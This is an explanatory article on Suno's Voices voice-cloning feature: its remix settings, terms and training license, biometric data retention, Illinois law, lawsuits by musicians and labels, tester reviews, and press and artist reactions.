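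According to Suno's *How do I enable or disable Remixes?*, every new song starts with Remix enabled and link-only visibility. Suno's *Why don't I see songs in my profile?* calls such songs "private by default" because they don't appear on the user's public profile, but anyone with the link can still open them. A subscriber who sends a friend a birthday song therefore also lets the friend, and anyone the friend shares the link with, make new versions of it.

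To prevent this, the subscriber opens the song's More Actions menu (the three dots), selects Visibility & Permissions and turns off Allow Remixes. Users can change this setting for any song at any time, according to Suno's *Remix FAQ's*. It is best to turn remixes off before sharing the link, because Suno does not promise to remove versions that other people have already made.

Remix covers four tools, and some expose the voice more than others. Adjust Speed only speeds up or slows down the performance. Reuse Prompt starts from the song's written instructions, so it may not carry the voice over at all. Cover performs the song again in a new style. Extend continues the song past its ending. If the singer stays the same, another user could have the voice sing words its owner never chose.

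Remixes link back to the original song, which credits the owner. According to Suno's *Can I monetize a Remix?*, allowing remixes doesn't give other people the right to make money from their versions. Neither rule helps much if the owner objects to the new lyrics, and the credit could make things worse by connecting their account to a song they dislike.

Turning off remixes also can't stop someone from recording a shared song and cloning the voice with another service. Professional singers already face this risk from their released music. For someone who has never published their singing, a song made with Voices could be the first public recording good enough to clone.

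### The rules for Voice Models

Suno's terms of service call a voice profile a Voice Model. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, captured the latest version on 4 September 2026 and had found no newer one by 21 October. The text is dated 10 August, but ConductAtlas gives 3 September as the date it took effect.

ConductAtlas' *Voice Model Creation and Restrictions* quotes the main clause from a capture made on 30 April. Anyone who creates a Voice Model agrees to the following:

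- They will create one only of their own voice.
- They won't use a recording that includes anyone else's voice.
- They are directing Suno to create a means of imitating their voice.
- Suno can remove the Voice Model if it decides "in our sole discretion" that the voice is not theirs.

ConductAtlas' *Voice Model Must Be Own Voice Only* confirms that the August text still bans using other people's voices. The ban covers more than impersonation. A band demo with a friend singing harmonies would break the rule, even if Suno's stem separation removed most of the friend's voice. The clause has no exception for a friend who agrees.

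Users agree that they are directing Suno, which probably protects the company. If somebody later complains that Suno imitated a voice, Suno can point out that a user asked for the imitation and declared that the voice was their own.

Suno also reserves a more general right to monitor, alter or remove Voice Models, according to ConductAtlas' *Suno May Monitor Alter or Remove Content and Voice Model*, which quotes the August text. So a profile is private from other users, but not from Suno. Suno could also remove an honest subscriber's profile by mistake, particularly if their speaking and singing voices are very different.

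Users may not use a Voice Model, Suno's imitation of their voice, to compete with Suno, according to ConductAtlas' *Commercial Use Restrictions by Subscription Tier*. This doesn't appear to stop them from singing elsewhere or making a separate clone with a rival service.

### The license and the training box

Suno's terms also give the company a license to whatever users submit, including the reference recording and probably the spoken phrase. ConductAtlas' *Broad License Grant to Suno Over All Content*, based on the April capture of the terms, quotes the license as worldwide, non-exclusive, sublicensable, royalty-free, perpetual and irrevocable. ConductAtlas' machine-written summary of the September version lists the same main features.

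Because the license is non-exclusive, singers can still use their recordings elsewhere and license them to others. "Sublicensable" means Suno can pass its rights on to another company. "Perpetual" and "irrevocable" mean a user can't end the license by closing their account.

Suno can use the recordings for training as well as for the user's own songs. ConductAtlas' *Perpetual AI Training License Over User Submissions*, also from April, quotes a clause in which users confirm that Suno needs no further permission from anyone to create their Voice Model or to "train, develop, fine-tune or otherwise improve" its service and AI models. Suno doesn't pay for these uses. ConductAtlas' *No Compensation for Content License Grant* reports that the August text rules out compensation for uses of a Voice Model by Suno "and other users". That phrase probably refers to remixes and covers, since other users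 can't select the profile themselves.

AI Musicpreneur reports that, at launch, the screen where users trimmed their recording also had a mandatory consent box with the same wording about permission to train. Intelligibberish's *AI Creative Tools Now Want Your Voice, Your Style, and Your Identity* (2026) gives the same account and adds that the permission covers Suno's whole system, not just the user's own voice profile.

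This box is separate from the one at the end of the process, where users affirm that they have the rights to the voice. Suno mentions only the second box in its how-to article. It may have moved or removed the first one since launch, or just left it out of the article. Suno could still train on the voice of a user who doesn't see the first box, because the terms allow training without it.

Training a model on a recording is harder to undo than making a voice profile, which belongs to one account and can be deleted by Suno. During training, developers run many recordings through the model and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that its output becomes more like them. Deleting a recording later doesn't change those numbers. The only sure way to remove the recording's influence is to retrain the model without it.

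One person's 90 seconds of singing would usually have a tiny effect on a model trained on a huge music collection. The model would be unlikely to start producing that voice for strangers, although models sometimes reproduce material that appears many times in their training data.

### How Suno uses and keeps voice data

Biometric information is data about a person's body or behavior that can identify them, such as a fingerprint or a set of measurements of their voice. ConductAtlas has a copy of Suno's privacy policy dated 23 June 2026, and had recorded no change to it by 21 October. Under that policy, Suno may:

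- collect and store voice recordings to create voice models and generate audio
- use biometric information to provide and develop its services, including training its models
- disclose this information to its affiliates and service providers for the same purposes

Affiliates are companies under the same ownership. Service providers are outside companies that do work such as storing data. An older version of the policy, Suno's *Privacy Notice* (2024), says that service providers' contracts require them to protect users' information and use it only for the services they provide. The notice and ConductAtlas' summary of the June policy both say that Suno does not sell users' information. For people in the UK and the European Economic Area, Suno processes data in the United States.

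Suno keeps biometric information for at most three years after a user's "last interaction with us", according to ConductAtlas' *Biometric Data Three-Year Retention Limit*. The quotation comes from the April capture, and the summary of the June policy gives the same limit. The three years start from the user's last contact with Suno, even if they stopped using Voices long before. If someone makes a voice profile in December 2026, stops using it after a week, and keeps making ordinary songs until December 2029, Suno could keep the voice data until December 2032.

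The limit may also not cover all of the data. It applies "to the extent" that Suno processes biometric information, but this wording doesn't define which data that includes. Suno might delete a speaker embedding after three years but keep the reference recording as ordinary content, which it can use under the perpetual license. A model trained on the recording would also remain.

Under the 2024 notice, users can email Suno to request deletion at any time, without waiting three years, and Suno will comply within a reasonable period. However, it can keep information it needs to run an account, meet a legal obligation or deal with a lawsuit, and data that no longer identifies the person. The notice predates Voices and has no specific time limit for biometric data, so it is only a rough guide to how Suno would handle a request about a voice profile.

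### Why some users cannot enroll

Suno's general service is open to people aged 13 and over, with a parent's or guardian's consent for those under 18, according to ConductAtlas' summary of the September terms. Voices is for adults only, so a 16-year-old can make songs with Suno's synthetic singers but not with their own voice. Suno gives no reason for the age limit. A likely one is that minors can often cancel contracts, which would make their permission to clone a voice less secure.

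Suno doesn't explain the location limit either, but biometric privacy law is a plausible reason. The European Union restricts the use of biometric data to identify people and usually requires explicit consent. Texas regulates voiceprints, but only its attorney general can enforce the law. Illinois lets individuals sue, which makes mistakes there especially expensive.

This is an inference, and other explanations are possible. For example, Suno's speech recognition may not work well enough in every language, or its agreements with music companies may cover only certain countries. Suno has not said whether Illinois is one of the excluded places.

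### What Illinois requires

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, lists voiceprints alongside fingerprints and scans of the face, hand and eye. Before a private company collects a person's voiceprint, it must:

1. tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the voiceprint
2. tell them in writing the specific purpose, and how long it will keep and use the voiceprint
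3. get a written release from them, which can be an electronic signature

The company also needs a public policy for destroying voiceprints. It must destroy each voiceprint when the print has served its original purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. It can't sell voiceprints, even with permission, and generally needs consent to disclose them.

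Suno's three-year limit closely matches the one in Illinois law, so the company probably had that law in mind. But the law's earlier deadline, when the original purpose is fulfilled, could matter for Voices. If that purpose is to let someone make songs in their own voice, it might end when they delete the profile. If the purpose also includes improving Suno's models, it is much harder to say when it has been fulfilled.

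A person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are greater. They don't have to show that the violation caused any further harm. In 2024 Illinois limited each person to one payment when a company repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. But if 20,000 people in Illinois made voice profiles and a court found that Suno had negligently failed to get proper releases, damages of $1,000 each would total $20 million.

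An ordinary recording of someone singing is not necessarily a voiceprint. Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, says in ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law* that if an AI company disputes that voiceprints can identify musicians much as fingerprints do, the musicians will have to prove it.

That would probably be easier to prove for Voices than for a model trained on songs, because Suno's verification step almost certainly computes something that distinguishes one voice from another. In a somewhat similar case, Whole Foods paid nearly $300,000 to settle claims that it used voiceprints to verify warehouse workers without their consent, according to ABA Journal. The settlement did not decide whether the workers were right. Suno has a defense that Whole Foods allegedly lacked, because Voices users tick a consent box.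 A court or an arbitrator would have to decide whether the box and the privacy policy meet every Illinois requirement.

### Woulard v. Suno

Musicians have filed two proposed class actions that accuse Suno of misusing their voices or identities. Both concern the training and output of Suno's song models, not the voice profiles that users create with Voices.

David Woulard, a Chicago firefighter and singer, and nine other plaintiffs filed the earlier lawsuit in federal court in Illinois on 16 October 2025, five months before Suno launched Voices. Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Suno copied nearly all the music of reasonable quality that it could find online. Most of the opening claims concern copyright, including claims that Suno copied recordings and lyrics and bypassed the technical barriers that protect them.

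The plaintiffs also allege that Suno extracted voiceprints from their performances without following the Illinois biometric law. They add a claim under the state's right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. These claims don't depend on Suno producing a copy of a particular song, because the plaintiffs object to how Suno collected and used the recordings.

The biometric claim could succeed even if the copyright claims fail. According to the complaint, Suno has hinted that its copying is fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Kugler points out that fair use is irrelevant to a biometric case, which depends on what data the company collected. Musicians have made similar voiceprint claims against Google and Uncharted Labs, a rival AI music company.

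### The Isbell class action

Jason Isbell and three other musicians filed the later class action on 31 August 2026, according to ArtistDirect's *Jason Isbell Leads Class-Action Lawsuit Against AI Music Generator Suno* (2026). They argue that a musician's identity is property and that Suno built the plaintiffs' identities into a commercial product. They want damages and a court order to stop Suno from using their identities. Stereogum's *Jason Isbell, David Lowery, & More Sue Suno* (2026) notes that the claims do not depend on copyright infringement.

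Sixteen more plaintiffs joined the case on 24 November, including The Chicks and the estates of Willie Colón and Sam Moore, according to *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026). The amended complaint relies on the Illinois biometric law and publicity rights in 14 states and Puerto Rico. The new plaintiffs also address one of Suno's objections, that the original four could not sue under the laws of states where they didn't live or on behalf of artists who had died.

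Suno says the claims have no merit and points to its handling of artist names in prompts. The plaintiffs allege that v6 still responds to those names. For example, they say Franz Nicolay's name produced accordion-led folk-punk and Willie Colón's produced salsa with trombones.

On 25 November, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss the case "in light of the new filing". This wording suggests that the motion was out of date because it responded to the old complaint. Suno can normally file another motion against the new complaint, so the denial is probably less of a victory for the musicians than it sounds when Houghton describes it as keeping the case alive.

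A win for the musicians would not automatically help Voices users. The musicians say they never agreed to let Suno use their voices or identities, whereas Voices users gave Suno permission. But if a court decided that a trained model contains voiceprints, Suno might have to explain how its three-year limit applies to models trained on users' recordings.

Suno's terms in force since September require users to take disputes to individual arbitration, a private process in which a neutral person decides the case, and to give up class actions and jury trials. The terms also limit Suno's total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid in the past six months, whichever is greater. For someone who pays monthly, the limit is $100 on Pro and $180 on Premier, well below the $1,000 for a negligent violation under Illinois law. An arbitrator or court might not enforce the limit against a claim under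 that law.

### Before making a voice profile

- Decide whether you would accept Suno training on your voice permanently. If not, don't enroll.
- If you have a recording or publishing contract, check that it lets you give Suno these rights.
- Use a recording with nobody else's voice on it.
- Read the consent boxes and take a screenshot, because Suno may change the wording later.
- Turn off Allow Remixes on each song before you share the link, unless you are happy for other people to use your voice in their versions.
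- If you stop using Voices, email privacy@suno.com, the address listed in ConductAtlas' *Voice Recording and Content Collection*. Ask Suno to delete the voice profile, the reference recording, the spoken phrase and any voiceprint made from them.

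## How users, the press and musicians received Voices

The few people who published tests of Voices mostly said the songs sounded recognizably like them, though not exactly, and recommended the feature for demos. News outlets covered the launch without trying the feature. Many musicians were already hostile to Suno, but they complained more about its training data and the flood of AI songs on streaming services than about Voices.

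### What testers heard

The most detailed account is from Josh Gilliland, a producer who hosts the podcast AI Music Revolution. Gilliland spent hours over several days in launch week testing Voices on several songs and genres, and thought the result sounded like Suno influenced by the singer rather than like the singer. The same settings gave a different voice almost every time, and the likeness faded in the second half of a song. Suno's Max Mode is meant to keep vocals consistent, but nobody appears to have published a test of it with Voices.

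A writer for Sonilo was happier in an article dated 13 April. Over a week of testing, they made a lo-fi indie track, a pop hook and a verse over a simple beat, and said all three sounded like their own voice with a slightly processed texture. In another April test, Create Make AI Music recorded a soft-rock sample, left every slider at its default and found the clone "pretty good". AI Musicpreneur's estimate of a 70% resemblance is consistent with both reviews.

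Most of these testers have something to sell or promote. Gilliland advertises a paid v5.5 guide in the episode, Create Make AI Music links to Suno's sign-up page, and Sonilo is a company blog. Their accounts are still useful because they describe what they made and what went wrong.

Other posts are closer to pure promotion. Sozai's *SUNO V5.5 Just CLONED ME!*, a transcript of a short video by an unnamed singer, promises that viewers' minds will be blown but doesn't say how closely the cloned voice resembled the singer's. None of the launch comments on Product Hunt, a site where people present new products, described a test of Voices. One praised v5.5 in much the same terms Suno uses, and others were questions about My Taste and DJ mixes.

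These posts are not a representative sample of users, because people who write tutorials usually know the software well, and people who tried Voices once and gave up are unlikely to write about it. The tests also date from the v5.5 period, and no comparable test with v6 seems to exist.

The testers were also judging their own voices. People hear themselves partly through the bones of the skull, so even an accurate recording can sound wrong to the person in it. Create Make AI Music thinks people are good at judging their own voices because they have heard themselves speak all their lives, but a friend who doesn't know which songs use the voice profile would be a better judge.

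Whittaker's *Suno v5.5 Review for Creators* reports that users disagreed about the sound of v5.5 as a whole. Some liked the extra control, while others complained of hiss, distortion, robotic vocals and flat emotion. Whittaker, who sells training for Suno users, quotes no individual complaints and doesn't separate songs made with Voices from other songs. Suno's FAQ has a troubleshooting entry for a voice that "doesn't sound like me", but Suno does not say how many users report this.

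### How settings and singing styles changed the result

Gilliland tried the full range of the influence slider:

| Audio Influence | What Gilliland heard |
|---|---|
| 25% | A hint of the singer's tone |
| 40–60% | A recognizable voice and a usable song |
| 75% | A closer likeness, but less stable sound |
| 100% | The closest likeness in short bursts, but often unusable |

Gilliland therefore recommends starting at 50, well below AI Musicpreneur's 80 to 85 and Suno's advice to set the slider "fairly high". They may have had different goals, since the setting that sounds most like the singer on one line can spoil a whole song. Someone who hears shimmering or distortion at 85 could try 50 before recording a new sample.

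The testers also disagree about what to sing. AI Musicpreneur recommends a sample that covers the singer's full range. Gilliland got odd vocal patterns from a recording with many vocal styles, and much better results from 20 to 30 seconds in one steady style. The singer in the Sozai transcript made separate clones for chest voice (the fuller sound of ordinary speech), falsetto, baritone and tenor, and picked the one that suited each song's range. This covers a wide range without mixing styles in one sample, but the singer has to verify each profile.

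In Gilliland's tests, very deep male voices came out sounding more like a generic AI singer than other voices did at similar settings. Gilliland doesn't say how many deep voices were tested, so this could be a problem with one or two recordings.

The tests provide less evidence about genre. Sonilo's three songs covered only a few gentle or simple styles, and Gilliland doesn't break down the results by genre. Create Make AI Music warns against using a soft sample for an aggressive song but did not publish a comparison of the two.

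### What people made with it

Demos were the most common use. Gilliland recommends Voices for trying out a composition before deciding how to record it, but not as the final vocal on a release. Sonilo's writer used it to mock up a chorus they couldn't sing well in one take. They also made a 15-second hook for an imaginary product advertisement, which sounded as if they had recorded it themselves. When they combined a clean vocal sample with a poorly written prompt, the voice was still recognizable but the song was boring.

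Suno also promoted Voices to people who don't sing, but first-hand reports from them are hard to find. *How to Make a Song in Suno with Your Own Voice*, a post on the website of the audio-software company LALAL.AI, quotes a Reddit user who was looking for software to make them sound "better and more polished" but still like themselves. The user was not reviewing Voices.

The two wishes can conflict, because correcting someone's singing removes some of what makes it theirs. Gilliland found that answering "professional" to the skill question on the profile form kept more of the singer's own habits, while choosing a lower level cleaned up the voice. Gilliland calls the difference audible, but results varied even with identical settings, so confirming it would take several songs at each level.

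No well-known musician appears to have said publicly that they use Voices. Some musicians use AI music tools in other ways. Fortune (2026) reports that Samuel Smith, a London singer-songwriter whose Parkinson's disease has largely stopped him playing guitar, hummed melodies into his phone and uploaded them to song generators such as Suno and Udio. He used the results to show other musicians what he wanted on an instrumental track, and they recorded the final version. A month before Voices launched, WBUR (2026) reported that Christopher "Topher" Townsend, a rapper in Mississippi, makes chart-topping gospel music with AI and sings none of it himself. Neither case shows a need for Voices, because Smith needed to communicate an arrangement and Townsend had an audience without using his own singing voice.

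RouteNote suggests that independent artists could use the phone version to record a vocal idea away from the studio and build a demo around it. It doesn't report anyone doing this, and it benefits when people finish more songs because it distributes music to streaming services.

### Demand and complaints about access

Suno says Voices was its most requested feature, but has not published how many people asked for it. LALAL.AI's post gives the claim some support by calling the Reddit user's question one of the most common on the Suno subreddit, though it doesn't give a count either.

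Few complaints about access have both a date and an identifiable source. The people who published tests in March and April already had paid plans. Sonilo considered Voices a good enough reason for regular Suno users to upgrade to Pro. When Suno added phone support in August, Music Business Worldwide and RouteNote reported that setup no longer required a computer, but neither quoted anyone who had been frustrated by that requirement.

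Access may still have mattered to users, because hands-on reviews would not include anyone whom Suno excluded because of their age, location or plan.

### What the press stressed

The main launch reports relied on Suno's announcement, and none described a test of Voices. The outlets differed in what they found important about the feature.

In The Verge, O'Brien focused on how v5.5 gave users more control over the result, whereas earlier updates had mostly improved audio quality and made vocals more natural. The article was fairly neutral, apart from O'Brien's doubt that the check could stop clones of celebrity voices. But the caption under Suno's launch image read "Slop yourself", using a common insult for low-quality AI content.

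The Decoder emphasized personalization and the lawsuits against Suno. Suno had said the new features would prepare the way for models it planned to launch with the music industry later in the year, which The Decoder took as a possible hint about how the lawsuits were going. Suno launched v6 with industry partners in September, but Universal and Sony were still suing it.

Music Business Worldwide pointed out that Suno had not yet released a licensed model. Days earlier, the outlet's founder, Tim Ingham, had noted that 114 days had passed since the Warner settlement without one. The outlet's August report on the phone launch also covered Suno's court cases and a November 2025 data breach that exposed personal information of more than 55 million users. The breach happened before Voices existed, so it could not have included voice profiles, but it is a reason to be cautious about giving Suno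 a recording of your voice.

We Rave You's *Suno v5.5 introduces Voice Cloning, Custom Models, and Taste Profiling* focused mainly on identity. The dance-music magazine called Voices a cautious move into "highly contested territory" and wondered whether producers would use it to sketch melodies, replace session singers on early demos, or produce finished vocals. It also noted that Suno claimed better fidelity but gave no measurement. Gilliland's tests suggest that v5.5 was realistic for sketches and early demos but not for finished vocals. Both We Rave You and Gilliland thought Custom Models might be more important than Voices.

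Music Ally, a music-business publication, focused more on deepfakes, recordings that falsely appear to feature a real person. According to RouteNote, Music Ally in August described the verification step as a way to help prevent fake tracks in the voices of established musicians.

Direct criticism of Voices was rare. One example is an episode of The Co-Write Room (2026), a podcast that describes its host, Raia, as a journalist and an "AI-powered media character". The episode told vocalists to read Suno's terms before uploading their voices, which is sound advice given the rights Suno takes. But its summary said the feature let "anyone" put a singer's vocal identity into AI songs, and didn't mention the verification step. Jack Righteous' *Your Voice, Your Style, Your Risk?* raised a milder concern, that a creator's voice is part of their brand as well as a sound.

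### The "Say No to Suno" campaign

On 23 February, a month before Voices launched, a group of artists and their representatives published an open letter titled "Say No to Suno" (Music Business Worldwide, *Artist representatives launch ‘Say No To Suno’ campaign*). The signatories included the heads of the Music Artist Coalition and the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance, and the musicians Tift Merritt and David Lowery.

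The Trichordist, an artists' rights site that Lowery edits, published the full letter in *As Suno Celebrated a $5.4 Billion Valuation, Artists Took Their Message* (2026). The letter compares Suno to the thieves who stole jewels from the Louvre. Its two main complaints are that Suno trained its models on musicians' work without permission and that the resulting songs reduce what those musicians earn from streaming.

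The second complaint depends on how streaming services pay. Spotify, Apple Music and several others divide a pool of money according to each artist's share of all streams, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. Suppose the pool is $1 million and there are 97 million streams, all of human-made music. An artist with 1 million of them earns about $10,309. If AI songs add 3 million streams, the payment falls to $10,000.

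The 3% in this example is the top of the range that the streaming service Deezer reported for AI music. Deezer also found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, and it does not pay for fraudulent streams. If a service removed 85% of the AI streams in the example, the artist would earn about $10,262, a loss of $47 instead of $309. The effect on musicians therefore depends heavily on how well each service detects fraud. Deezer's figures cover all AI music, not just songs from Suno.

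Suno had presented its openness as a benefit to fans. Its chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, argued for "open studios, not walled gardens", meaning by the latter services that don't let users take AI songs elsewhere. The letter replied that controlled services had rescued the music business from the piracy of the Napster era. Voices makes this dispute more personal for subscribers, who may be especially keen to release songs they sing on.

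The campaign continued after Voices launched, with much the same message. On 3 June, a plane towed a "Say No to Suno" banner over an investor conference in Santa Monica. Suno announced more than $400 million in new funding the same day.

Suno also met public hostility in late August, when it ran an advertisement featuring the singer Mary J. Blige. The dispute was about an endorsement rather than a cloned voice. The headline of Stereogum's *Mary J. Blige Did A Fucking Suno Commercial* (2026) reflects the reaction. Stereogum's *Suno Pulls Reviled Mary J. Blige Ad, Claims They Were Misled* (2026) reports that Suno soon withdrew the advertisement and said that a person had falsely claimed to represent Blige.

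### Lawsuits and licensing deals

Suno was in legal disputes with some music companies while signing deals with others. The table draws mainly on Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*, published on 9 September, and some cases may have changed since.

| Company or group | Dealings with Suno |
|---|---|
| Universal and Sony | Have been suing over training data since June 2024 |
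| Warner | Joined that lawsuit, settled in November 2025 and licensed music for v6 |
| BMG and Believe | Signed licensing deals in 2026 |
| GEMA, Germany | Won a copyright ruling in Munich on 31 July 2026, which Suno may appeal |
| Koda, Denmark | Sued in November 2025 |
| Round Hill Music | Sued on 17 August 2026 and says damages could approach or exceed $1 billion |
| SOCAN, Canada | Sued on 2 September 2026 |

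The Universal and Sony case could become very expensive for Suno. The original complaint listed 560 works, and US law allows up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, or $84 million in total. The labels want to expand the case to more than 61,000 recordings, which would raise the maximum above $9 billion. In September, Suno admitted training on audio from YouTube, but it disputed the labels' right to bring a claim over how it had downloaded that audio. It also accused them of trying to extend a monopoly over music.

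There were more cases after v6. In November, Eminem's publisher sued over songs that allegedly copied the rapper's lyrics (Loupia, 2026, *Suno fait l’objet de deux nouvelles plaintes pour des imitations présumées*).

Suno says it trained v6 without music from Universal or Sony. It told Music Business Worldwide that the "user data" in the training was people's preferences between pairs of generated songs, not audio they had uploaded. If so, v6 was not trained on subscribers' reference recordings, though Suno's terms still allow the company to train on them.

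Some musicians are also dissatisfied with the licensing deals. The American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner on 5 June, claiming the labels licensed its members' recordings to AI companies without paying or crediting the players, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians union sues UMG and Warner Music*. Complete Music Update's *US musicians’ union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026) specifies that the part of the lawsuit about Suno concerns Warner. Later that month, 31 groups argued in an open letter that AI companies should approach artists and songwriters first about such rights, Music Business Worldwide reported.

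Voices differs most from the practices musicians were protesting against in that subscribers choose to give Suno their own voices, while Warner selected the recordings for v6 on behalf of its artists. Preventing someone from cloning a bandmate's voice is a separate problem from paying musicians for the songs in Suno's training data, so neither licensing more music nor a perfect voice check would solve both.

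### Singers' unions and labels

No singers' union or major label appears to have commented publicly on Voices itself. The closest thing is the *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE AGREEMENT*, part of a contract between record companies and SAG-AFTRA, the US union that represents many recording artists. It defines a digital voice replica in general terms, as a digitally generated copy of a particular artist's voice that people can readily identify and that replaces an actual performance.

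A good likeness made with Voices would fit that description, but the definition also requires the replica to come exclusively from recordings of that artist. Suno's song model learned from many other people's music, so lawyers could dispute whether a voice profile qualifies. The contract covers dealings between artists and record companies, and doesn't directly regulate what subscribers do on Suno.

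In July, SAG-AFTRA also joined the record industry's trade bodies in proposing labels for AI-generated music on streaming services. Suno responded that transparency is important, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno, sued by major labels, says ‘transparency is important’*. Songs made with Voices are awkward to label because the singer named on a song may have written it and supplied the voice without singing any of the finished recording.
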